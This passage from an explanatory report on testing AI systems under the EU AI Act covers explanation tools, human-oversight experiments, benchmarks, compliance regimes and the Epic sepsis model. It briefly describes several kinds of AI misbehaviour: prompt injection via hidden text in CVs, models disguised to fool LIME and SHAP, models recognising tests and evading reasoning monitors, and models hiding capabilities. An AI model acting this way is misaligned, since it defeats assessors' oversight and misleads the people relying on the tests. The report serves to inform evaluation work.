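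LIME ranked the harmless input first for every test case in two of the datasets and for 91% in the third. The trick worked against SHAP in 84% to 100% of cases. It worked less well when the model used two harmless inputs, because SHAP tends to divide importance among several inputs. The versions built to fool SHAP made the original biased decision in only 75% to 91% of test cases, while those built to fool LIME always made it.

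The experiment shows that a dishonest provider could do this, but not that any provider has. The disguised model still based its decisions about real people on race or gender, so comparing selection rates across groups would have exposed the bias. Assessors should therefore never accept explanations in place of fairness tests.

*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. As with other kinds of robustness, a defence against a known attack may not stop a new one.

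### When explanation tools disagree

Explanation methods can disagree even about models that were not built to mislead. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where one tool showed that a past bankruptcy had favoured refusal and another showed that it had favoured approval.

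Krishna and colleagues used these complaints to define measures of how far explanations agree. "Feature agreement", for example, is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. If each tool lists the five inputs that most affected an applicant's score, and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.6. The tools could still rank those three differently or differ on whether each one helped the applicant. Their tests of six explanation methods on four datasets confirmed that disagreement was common.

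The researchers also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. The samples were small, but conflicting explanations are a problem for an assessment because a company can submit the one it prefers.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would make reports more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

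Explanations are most useful for deciding what to test. If SHAP gives a lot of weight to an applicant's university, the company can delete university names from all 2,000 CVs, run the screener again and count the decisions that change. This ablation test measures the program's behaviour directly. A low Shapley value is less informative, because another input, such as home town, may be acting as a proxy.

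A company that also wants to use explanations as evidence that recruiters can interpret the scores has to test recruiters. Krishna and colleagues cite research in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes.

### What the technical documentation must contain

Annex IV of the AI Act lists the contents of the technical documentation. For the CV screener, they include:

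- the intended purpose, the version and the instructions for use
- how the company built the program, including any models or tools from other firms
- what the program optimises for, and the reasons for the main design choices and assumptions
- where the training data came from, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned it
- the test procedures, metrics and signed reports
- known limitations, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and accuracy for specific groups of people
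- the measures for human oversight, including those that help employers interpret the output
- the risk management system, cybersecurity measures and any changes planned in advance
- the standards applied, the declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring the program after release

The item on specific groups requires the company to report recall for groups A and B as well as its overall recall of 86%, which doesn't show the gap between the two groups.

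An assessor can learn a lot by comparing sections of the file. For example, if the design section describes a program that predicts job performance, but the data section describes labels from recruiters who only read CVs, the program predicts recruiters' opinions instead.

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) offer a checklist to help with such a file. Working with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they divided Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act into 94 items and wrote 488 questions about them. One question is which candidate features the company assumes will predict job performance. As evidence, they suggest the language model's instructions, reports of ablation tests and the views of experts in the field.

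These questions are better than "Do you have a data policy?" because they are hard to answer without having done the work. But Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation of the toolkit to future research, so nobody knows yet whether companies that answer all 488 questions build better screeners.

They also list model cards as evidence. A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, test results and limits. If the screener uses another firm's language model, the card may be the company's best source of information about it. But the firm that sells the model writes the card, and the card describes the model in general, not how well it reads nurses' CVs. The CV-screening company remains responsible for the conformity assessment even if the card leaves out something the company needs.

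*Invisible Filters* (2025) cites a 2020 review of commercial hiring tools, which found that vendors often disclosed no meaningful technical documentation and gave no evidence for their claims to have reduced bias. The review predates the AI Act, which made technical documentation compulsory.

### Asking for proof that a policy worked

A company can sometimes complete a process check with only a written policy, as the earlier example from the AI Verify Foundation showed. Other checks on the same subject can be much more demanding.

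| Subject | Proof that a policy exists | Proof that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Telling applicants about the program | A policy on communication | The application forms of ten employers, as an applicant sees them |
| Approving releases | A rule that a manager must sign off each version | Sign-off and release dates for every version in the past year |
| Complaints | A complaints procedure | Twenty complaints, each traced to its outcome |
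| Overriding the program | A page in the manual | The number of errors that recruiters corrected in a test |

Evidence that a policy exists is weak evidence of what people do, but it still has some value. An organization without a complaints procedure probably has no complaints log to inspect, and an employee who wants to object to a hasty release can cite a written policy.

Records that people create in the course of their work, such as software logs, are more convincing than documents they write for an assessor. It also matters who picks the records, because a company asked for 20 complaints can choose 20 that ended well. Even if the 20 are picked at random and the assessor finds that staff handled all of them properly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The assessor would have to trace 59 complaints without finding a failure to bring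 that upper limit below 5%.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 is about whether a person can override the system, not whether a person is present.

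Buscemi and colleagues list seven ways to check human oversight, such as confirming that an operator can take control and that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. They classify all seven as controls rather than tests. The CV screener would pass the check on manual override if it had a button for moving a rejected applicant to the shortlist, even if nobody ever pressed it.

Recruiters may never have a reason to press the button. If they see only the 730 people on the shortlist, they can catch the 130 who are unqualified but none of the 100 qualified applicants the program rejected. Reading all 1,270 rejected applications at five minutes each would take one person more than 100 hours. Reading only the 200 from applicants to whom the program gave a 10% to 49% chance would take about 17 hours and would cover 60 of the 100 wrongful rejections.

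Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, even though the bias occurs among the deployer's staff, partly for organisational reasons. For example, the provider of a recruitment tool can display a warning, but it can't stop an employer from giving recruiters only 30 seconds per CV. Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody knows the right answer.

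### Testing whether reviewers catch errors

An experiment on cases with known answers solves that last problem. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see only the AI's prediction, and people who also see reasons for it. It also recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups of applicants than for others.

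The company could run such an experiment on the 200 near misses, 60 of whom are qualified. It would mix them with other applications so that recruiters could not guess the program's decision, then show that decision to half the recruiters. None of the recruiters should have helped to label the test set. The table gives invented results for the case where the original shortlist stays unchanged.

| Result | Decision hidden | Decision shown |
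|---|---|---|
| Qualified people added to the shortlist (of 60) | 48 | 18 |
| Unqualified people added (of 140) | 28 | 7 |
| Final recall | 648 / 700 = 92.6% | 618 / 700 = 88.3% |
| Final precision | 648 / 806 = 80.4% | 618 / 755 = 81.9% |

Thirty qualified people missed an interview because recruiters saw "reject" on the screen. A company that looked only at the final figures might miss this, because recall rose in both groups and precision was higher when recruiters saw the decision. The obvious remedy is to hide the program's decision until the recruiter has made their own.

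The experiment also has to count the unqualified applicants whose rejections recruiters reverse, because recruiters who reversed every rejection would catch every wrongful one. It needs enough recruiters as well as enough decisions.

Medical researchers have tested human oversight of AI more often than makers of hiring software have. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read the same 20 scans with and without AI. The two readings were at least four weeks apart so that the radiologists would not remember the scans. The AI gave a false alarm on half of the scans.

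*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience gave only partial protection, as the figures for the most experienced radiologists were 82% and 46%. A 30% error rate is unusually high for an AI, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real clinics.

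### What experiments with hiring decisions have found

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other racial group, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes per vacancy and worked either without advice or with recommendations from a simulated AI with varying degrees of racial bias.

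For well-paid jobs, people who saw no advice chose more White than non-White candidates about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-White candidates. When the AI favoured White candidates 74% of the time, people did so 75% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices in some conditions.

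The experiment measures deference, not missed errors. Since the four candidates were about equally good, following the AI was a cheap way to break a tie, and no single choice was a mistake. The participants were also members of an online panel, and many had little experience of hiring. (Wilson and colleagues discarded 345 of 2,300 trials because the participant had picked the unsuitable candidate. That makes sense in a study of bias, but an employer that tests its own recruiters should keep such cases, because inattention is one of the things it needs to know about.)

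*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with an AI that favoured men and Germans. Those with an AI learned beforehand which kind they had.

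Participants were no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than the fair one. Despite the warning, the discriminatory AI turned a slight preference for women into a preference for men, which weakens the case for a law that relies on awareness. Yet participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when the gap in grades was fairly wide, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias, and found that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

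The two experiments differ too much for either to give a general rate of deference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. People can also improve on an AI system's results. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used data from a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, especially when they deliberated for longer.

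An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should make tests of human oversight compulsory. Its authors found that people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The case for compulsory tests seems strong for hiring software, because an override button and a training certificate are little evidence that recruiters will catch its errors. The provider could test its interface before the sale, but the result would apply only to similar working conditions. If the recruiters in the test had five minutes per CV, the instructions for use should say so, because an employer that allows 30 seconds can't expect its recruiters to catch as many errors.

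## Testing general-purpose models and applications built on them

The CV screener has had one task so far, so the company could ask recruiters for the right answers and count the mistakes. Suppose the company now builds a version in which another firm's large language model summarizes each CV and the company's own software scores the summary. The language model can also write poems, repair computer code and answer medical questions. The AI Act calls it a general-purpose model, and it has no single intended purpose against which anyone could validate it.

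The developer of a general-purpose model can't collect correct answers for every task that customers might think of, and many tasks have no single correct answer. Developers therefore test a selection of abilities and dangers, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method of scoring the answers. The score describes how the model did on those questions, and may not predict how well it would do on a particular task, such as reading nurses' CVs.

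### The model and the application

The new screener combines a language model with a PDF reader, standing instructions (the "system prompt") and scoring software. If the instructions limit each summary to 100 words, the model may leave out a nursing licence. The model's developer could not have found this fault because it has never seen the instructions.

Some risks change when a model becomes part of an application. If the application screens résumés, for example, a candidate could hide white text in theirs that instructs the model to praise them. Testers call this an indirect prompt injection. The risk arises when a program reads documents written by strangers, so a chatbot that receives only its user's questions doesn't face it.

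The company therefore has to run the whole program on applicants with known answers, as it did before, and again when it switches to another model. The law likewise requires the company, as the provider of a high-risk system, to assess that system, and gives the model's developer separate duties.

### How COMPL-AI derives tests from the AI Act

COMPL-AI is a benchmark suite that tests the language model alone. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) began with six principles from the Act's recitals, such as transparency and technical robustness. They sorted the Act's provisions under these principles and restated them as 18 technical requirements, each a property that researchers already study in language models. They then looked for existing benchmarks that measure each property. INSAIT, one of the institutes behind the project, reports that the suite has 27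 benchmarks.

| Provision of the AI Act | Technical requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15, robustness | Robustness and predictability | Asks exam questions again with spelling errors, in dialect or paraphrased |
| Article 15, cybersecurity | Cyberattack resilience | Tries to make the model break its rules or reveal its instructions |
| Article 13, output that deployers can interpret | Interpretability | Compares the model's confidence with its accuracy |
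| Article 50, telling people that they are dealing with AI | Disclosure of AI presence | Asks 74 questions to which the model must answer that it is not human |
| Article 50, marking AI-generated text | Traceability | Looks for a hidden watermark, including after paraphrasing |
| Article 13, explaining output | Explainability | None |

Only 12 of the 18 requirements have their own measurement. For two others the developer fills in a form, two more summarise results from elsewhere in the suite, and Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate test for the last two, explainability and "corrigibility". The principle of human oversight produced no requirements, because it concerns how people deploy a system and not the model by itself.

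Some of the links to the law are loose. Corrigibility comes from Article 7, which places no duty on developers. It lists what the Commission should consider when adding uses to the high-risk list, including how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. The interpretability test measures calibration, which is useful, but a recruiter may not understand even a well-calibrated score.

### How COMPL-AI combines the scores

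COMPL-AI converts every benchmark result to a number between 0 and 1. It averages the benchmarks under each requirement, then the requirements under each principle, then the principles. Guldimann and colleagues use simple averages because the Act doesn't rank its requirements.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, one of the first models tested, shows what this does. It scored 0.89 for capabilities, 0.98 for interpretability, 0.97 for disclosure and 0 for traceability, since its text carried no watermark:

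(0.89 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0) / 4 = 0.71

So the model got 0.71 for transparency even though its text wasn't marked. Averaging this with the scores for the other four principles that have tests gave an overall score of 0.84. Averaging the individual requirements directly gives 0.81. Neither figure is wrong, but an average lets a developer make up for missing one requirement by exceeding another, which a law that doesn't rank its requirements doesn't allow.

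Missing results complicate comparisons too. COMPL-AI's scores leave out any benchmark that testers couldn't run on a model. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus got 0.64 for transparency partly because it had no interpretability result. If it had matched GPT-4 Turbo's 0.98 for interpretability, its transparency score would have been 0.72.

### The first results and the present version

The first results, from October 2024, are now out of date. Guldimann and colleagues ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, whose overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. Fairness was the weakest area, with scores between 0.37 and 0.63, and the smaller models were noticeably less robust. The Star's *Exclusive-EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* (2024) reported averages of 0.75 or above on the public leaderboard for models from five leading developers.

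A model could fail badly in one area and still have a respectable average. The Chinese model Yi-34B scored 0.75 overall but 0.36 for disclosure, so it correctly answered only about 27 of the 74 questions on whether it was human. All 12 models scored a perfect 1 for privacy, but the limits of the test make this weak evidence that they protect personal data. The testers had no access to the training data, so they checked whether the models had memorised personal details from a public collection of text, and found none.

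The current version of *COMPL-AI*, from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, runs on Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. COMPL-AI's developers are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy or whose questions have leaked into training data, and they plan to cover the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The project's page lists 27 benchmarks, although it gives the total as 23. Nine of the 27 measure capabilities such as mathematics and programming, and none covers privacy, copyright or watermarks.

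Scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable, even on the same benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, the old version could read the probability the model gave each option, while the new one grades the model's written answer.

### Why a high score is not legal conformity

COMPL-AI has no pass mark. Guldimann and colleagues say they can't translate scores into statements about compliance until standards exist, and they describe the suite as unofficial. They also conclude that none of the 12 models complied with the Act, mainly because the developers disclosed too little about their training and data, which no benchmark score could make up for.

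The simpler reason for the CV-screening company is that COMPL-AI tests the model, whereas the company has to show that its screener meets the requirements. A score of 0.84 doesn't show how many qualified applicants the screener rejects. Tao and colleagues, who included COMPL-AI among their 12 compliance checkers, warn that relying on such tools may create a false sense of compliance. The warning seems fair, although COMPL-AI's developers are more open about its limits than most.

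The suite is still useful for choosing between models, for example by showing whether one is much easier than another to trick into ignoring its instructions. But Buscemi and colleagues point out that the benchmark set is fixed, so the company will need other tests for anything specific to hiring.

### Singapore's starter kit and Project Moonshot

Singapore starts from the application instead. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the regulator that helped create AI Verify, published the final version of its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* in January 2026. The kit is voluntary and covers five risks: inaccurate or invented output, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat the safeguards.

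A company first decides which of these risks matter for its application and sets a threshold for each. It then tests the output of the whole application before testing the parts. For bias, IMDA recommends comparing results between groups and changing a single attribute to see whether the decision changes. The CV-screening company could swap the first name on each CV and screen the CV again.

Testing the parts can reveal faults even when the output is correct, such as a right answer based on the wrong document. The company could check whether each summary contains every licence on the CV before looking at any scores.

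Project Moonshot is open-source software for running such tests. One of its tests, described in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, uses another language model to grade an application from A to E on data leakage. The software seems to have lagged behind the guidance. In February 2026, AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* still described the four risks in an earlier draft, which left out bias in decisions, the risk a hiring company would look for first. AI Verify's older toolkit has bias tests that can fill some of the gap.

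The kit does not set a universal pass mark either. For illegal or very dangerous content, IMDA suggests a threshold of zero failures on known tests. In other cases, it suggests comparing the application with human performance, similar products, the underlying model or the previous version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses.

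IMDA advises companies to set thresholds before the test but lets them relax the thresholds afterwards if they document good evidence for doing so, for example that the failures were harmless. A company that has just failed has a strong incentive to find such evidence, so a reader of the test report should ask for the original threshold.

The recommended test sizes are small: at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If an application passes all of 50 prompts, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 200 prompts the limit is 1.5%. To illustrate how hard rare failures are to find, IMDA gives a figure of about 10,000 prompts for detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. That is a mistake. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

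1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 63%

and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

### What the assurance pilot found

Much of the kit's advice comes from a 2025 pilot that paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how they tested real applications, nearly all of them already in use. Neither IMDA nor the foundation asked to see the test results, so the pilot provides evidence about how to test applications but not about how often they failed.

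The testers used public benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications, mostly for general risks such as offensive content. A public benchmark can't show whether a hospital's program has summarised a colonoscopy correctly. Finding or creating suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported for 13 applications. Most tests used a few hundred cases, and many took 50 to 100 hours of work.

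One of the 17 was a candidate-screening tool from the company MIND Interview. Its tester, Fairly, calculated "impact ratios", the selection-rate ratios used in the four-fifths rule, by sex, by race and by the two combined. The combined ratios can reveal gaps that the separate ones miss.

Changi General Hospital's application for summarising medical reports shows why it is useful to test each step of an application separately. The application extracts facts from a patient's reports and recommends follow-up under medical guidelines. The tester, Softserve, compared the extracted facts with an expert's list, then ran those facts through the guidelines' decision tree to find the correct recommendation. If the final advice was wrong, the hospital could tell whether the error came from extracting the facts or applying the guidelines. Both checks used ordinary code rather than another AI model to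 assess the results.

The pilot's successor, which is still running, opened in July 2025, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database.

### China's question banks and pass rates

China has set numerical requirements, which the EU and Singapore avoided. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security requirements for generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk in five groups and requires providers to build banks of test questions and reach set pass rates.

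| Questions | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in the minimum sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable | 100 |
| That the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| That the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

The third row is a sensible addition. Without it, a model that refused everything would pass the second test.

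A sample of 1,000 measures the overall rate quite well. A model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of passing, and one at 92% would almost always pass. The test is much weaker for any single risk. The bank needs only 20 questions for each of 14 of the 31 types, and a random half of a 2,000-question bank would include about ten of each 20. A model could get every question wrong on seven of those types and still pass with about 93%, if it made no other mistakes.

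Providers write their own questions, so they can make them easy. The standard also bases acceptable answers on Chinese law. Eight of the 31 types concern violations of "core socialist values", including content that undermines state power. A pass is therefore partly evidence of censorship, and an EU regulator would learn little from it about a hiring tool.

Even so, the fixed numbers have an advantage over Singapore's flexible thresholds, because a provider can't lower the 90% overall minimum after seeing its results. The standard would detect more problems if it also set a minimum for each type of risk.

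### Benchmarks that measure something else

All three approaches assume that the questions measure what they are said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half had unclear or contested definitions of what they were meant to measure, which is common with ideas such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

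One of the review's examples concerns mathematics questions from an exam that pupils sit without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. The review covers how researchers designed and reported the benchmarks, so it doesn't show that half of all scores are wrong. Still, a company should read some of a benchmark's questions before citing a score from it.

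**Questions in the training data.** Leakage is hard to avoid with language models because they learn from huge amounts of internet text, and many benchmarks are published online. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect using about 1,200 new problems written in the style of a popular public set. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little difference. Leaked questions therefore don't explain all progress, but nobody can tell from a model's score on the public set alone whether it would do worse on new problems. The CV-screening company can avoid most of this problem by testing on applications that have never been online.

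**Sensitivity to wording.** Changes that a person would ignore can alter a model's answers. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied layout details such as spacing and punctuation around the same questions. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between two formats. That model is old and small, and the average effect was far smaller. Still, two laboratories can get different scores from the same model and questions without either making a mistake. A test report should include the exact prompt and preferably results for several wordings.

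### Errors by AI graders

Marking thousands of free-text answers by hand is slow, so testers often use a second language model as the grader. In Singapore's pilot, testers did this in 13 or 14 of the 17 tests (the report gives both figures). IMDA warns that such graders can give inconsistent verdicts, score longer answers higher and share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect.

The grader's instructions can also specify the wrong test. The AI Verify Foundation notes that a common measure of "faithfulness" may check that the source supports every claim in an answer, or only that the source doesn't contradict any of them. An invented but harmless-sounding qualification in a CV summary would fail the first check but pass the second. A grader may also give every fact in a summary equal weight, even though a summary of a colonoscopy report can be worthless if it omits the number of polyps.

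Suppose a grader misses 20% of unacceptable answers and wrongly fails 2% of acceptable ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are unacceptable, it catches 40 and wrongly fails 19 acceptable answers. The reported failure rate is 5.9%, close to the true 5%, but about a third of the reported failures are acceptable answers, and ten real failures are missing.

If the developers then cut the unacceptable answers to ten, the grader reports about 28. The true rate has fallen by four-fifths, but the reported rate has fallen by only about half. The better the application becomes, the more the result depends on the grader's mistakes. People should therefore re-mark a random sample of the answers, including ones that the grader passed, and the report should give both of the grader's error rates. Several AI graders help less than they seem to if they tend to make the same mistakes.

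### Models that recognise a test

The tests described so far assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use, but that is becoming harder to assume. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two findings from the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's report on its safety tests of the model. The model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

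Together, the two findings make good test results harder to interpret. Testers often learn that a model has recognised a test because its reasoning mentions it. If a model can keep things out of its reasoning, the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that it did not recognise the test. A good result could then mean that the model is safe, or that it behaves safely only when it recognises a test.

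This matters most for tests of dangerous or dishonest behaviour, which tend to use invented and slightly dramatic situations. If a CV screener is tested with a job application that someone really sent to an employer, the language model inside it has few signs that it is being tested. That is another reason to test AI applications with material from ordinary use, though it doesn't help a developer who needs to know whether a model would assist in an attack that has never happened.

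### What the EU's code of practice requires

The AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models their own duties, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to meet them. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all such developers. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies to developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that, before releasing a model, signatories must write a safety framework that sets out risk categories, what triggers an evaluation and how they will reduce risks.

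The code addresses the opposite risk from the one with the CV screener, whose maker might be tempted to report too high an accuracy. Tests for dangerous capabilities risk producing a score that is too low, either because the testers gave the model too little time, poor instructions or no tools, or because the model hid what it could do. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods at least as good as the state of the art to minimise both problems. They must also match the effort that people who might misuse the model could manage, which can mean giving it extra computing time or further training.

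Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what the evaluators should get, including access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards, past test results, and enough time. A developer is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could become a large loophole, since the developer runs the search and has an interest in finding no one.

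Under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. The policy research centre CSET describes the code as operational guidance, and the code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission can still find that a signatory has not complied. The Act has no conformity assessment for general-purpose models, so no notified body is involved and the model gets no CE marking.

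A signature is even less useful to the CV-screening company as evidence, because the code covers the developer's duties and not the company's. The company can use the documentation that Article 53 requires the developer to give to firms that build on its model, which covers the model's capabilities and limitations. If the documentation shows that the model summarises poorly in Polish, the company knows to add CVs in Polish to its test.

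## Checking whether test results hold in real use

The CV-screening company tested its program on 2,000 applications it had collected itself. Employers will use the program in later years, on applications submitted through other online forms by other people, who may know that software reads them. Statisticians call a difference between test data and the data in use "distribution shift". It can make a test result wrong for a particular employer even if nobody made a mistake in the test.

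### When fewer applicants are qualified

As the earlier example of a specialist post showed, precision falls when fewer applicants are qualified. The size of the fall depends on the prevalence, the share of applicants who are qualified, which was 35% in the test:

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the prevalence and FPR is the false-positive rate. In the table, recall stays at 85.7% and FPR at 10%, as in the test, and only the prevalence among 2,000 applicants changes.

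| Prevalence | Qualified, shortlisted | Unqualified, shortlisted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 600 | 130 | 82% |
| 20% | 343 | 160 | 68% |
| 10% | 171 | 180 | 49% |
| 5% | 86 | 190 | 31% |
| 1% | 17 | 198 | 8% |

The program recognises qualified people as well in the bottom row as in the top one, but the bottom row has more unqualified people for it to misclassify. The company required a precision of at least 80%, and by this formula the program achieves that only where about 32% or more of the applicants are qualified. The instructions for use should therefore state the share of test applicants who were qualified.

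Even this calculation may be too optimistic. A famous hospital might attract many people who narrowly miss the requirements. They are harder than people who applied on a whim to tell apart from qualified applicants, so the false-positive rate would rise too.

### Other ways in which use differs from the test

Data entry varies between customers. One employer's online form might store the applicant's licence in a separate field that never reaches the program, and the company may not have simulated this before release.

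Accuracy can also fall over time even if the software doesn't change. For example, training data that end in 2024 contain no examples of a nursing qualification introduced in 2026, so the program may reject more and more of the people who hold it.

People also change their behaviour in response to the program. Once applicants learn that it favours the wording of the job advert, they will copy that wording, which will then no longer distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones. This is hard to test in advance because applicants start doing it only once the program is in use.

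### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case of a model that did worse outside its developer's tests comes from American hospitals. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment makes survival more likely. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that regularly recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

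*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had supplied none of the development data. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of them.

The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, and only 12% of these alerts were for patients with sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Doctors had promptly given antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients it did identify, and only 183 had not received them promptly.

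In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis patients, although hospitals bill differently, and it dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis used a different definition but wasn't wrong.

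Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. The hospital's choice of alert threshold can't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. Michigan also set its threshold at six, within Epic's recommended range of five to eight.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the timing mattered. The study calculated results for 77,582 stays at the same hospitals three times, each time counting only predictions made before a different cutoff.

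| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases identified | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that doctors had begun treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's inputs included orders for antibiotics, a form of leakage, so a high score often came after a doctor already suspected sepsis. When the prediction would have been most useful, the model did no better than guessing, though doctors had also recorded less about the patients by then, which may account for part of the drop. The developer's test had measured something less useful than hospitals needed. Unusual patients were probably not the main problem, since the AUC at Michigan was 0.87 with every prediction included, higher than Epic's own figure.

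Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Hospitals train it on their own patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and it outperformed the first version at every site.

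The sepsis alert system still needed local checking. To identify 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, on a scale of 0 to 100. At those thresholds, precision was between 13% and 26%. Staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours.

The new model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how quickly they do one. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before they had a usable score. Wong and colleagues left these patients out of the accuracy figures. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases identified there from 60% to about 42%.

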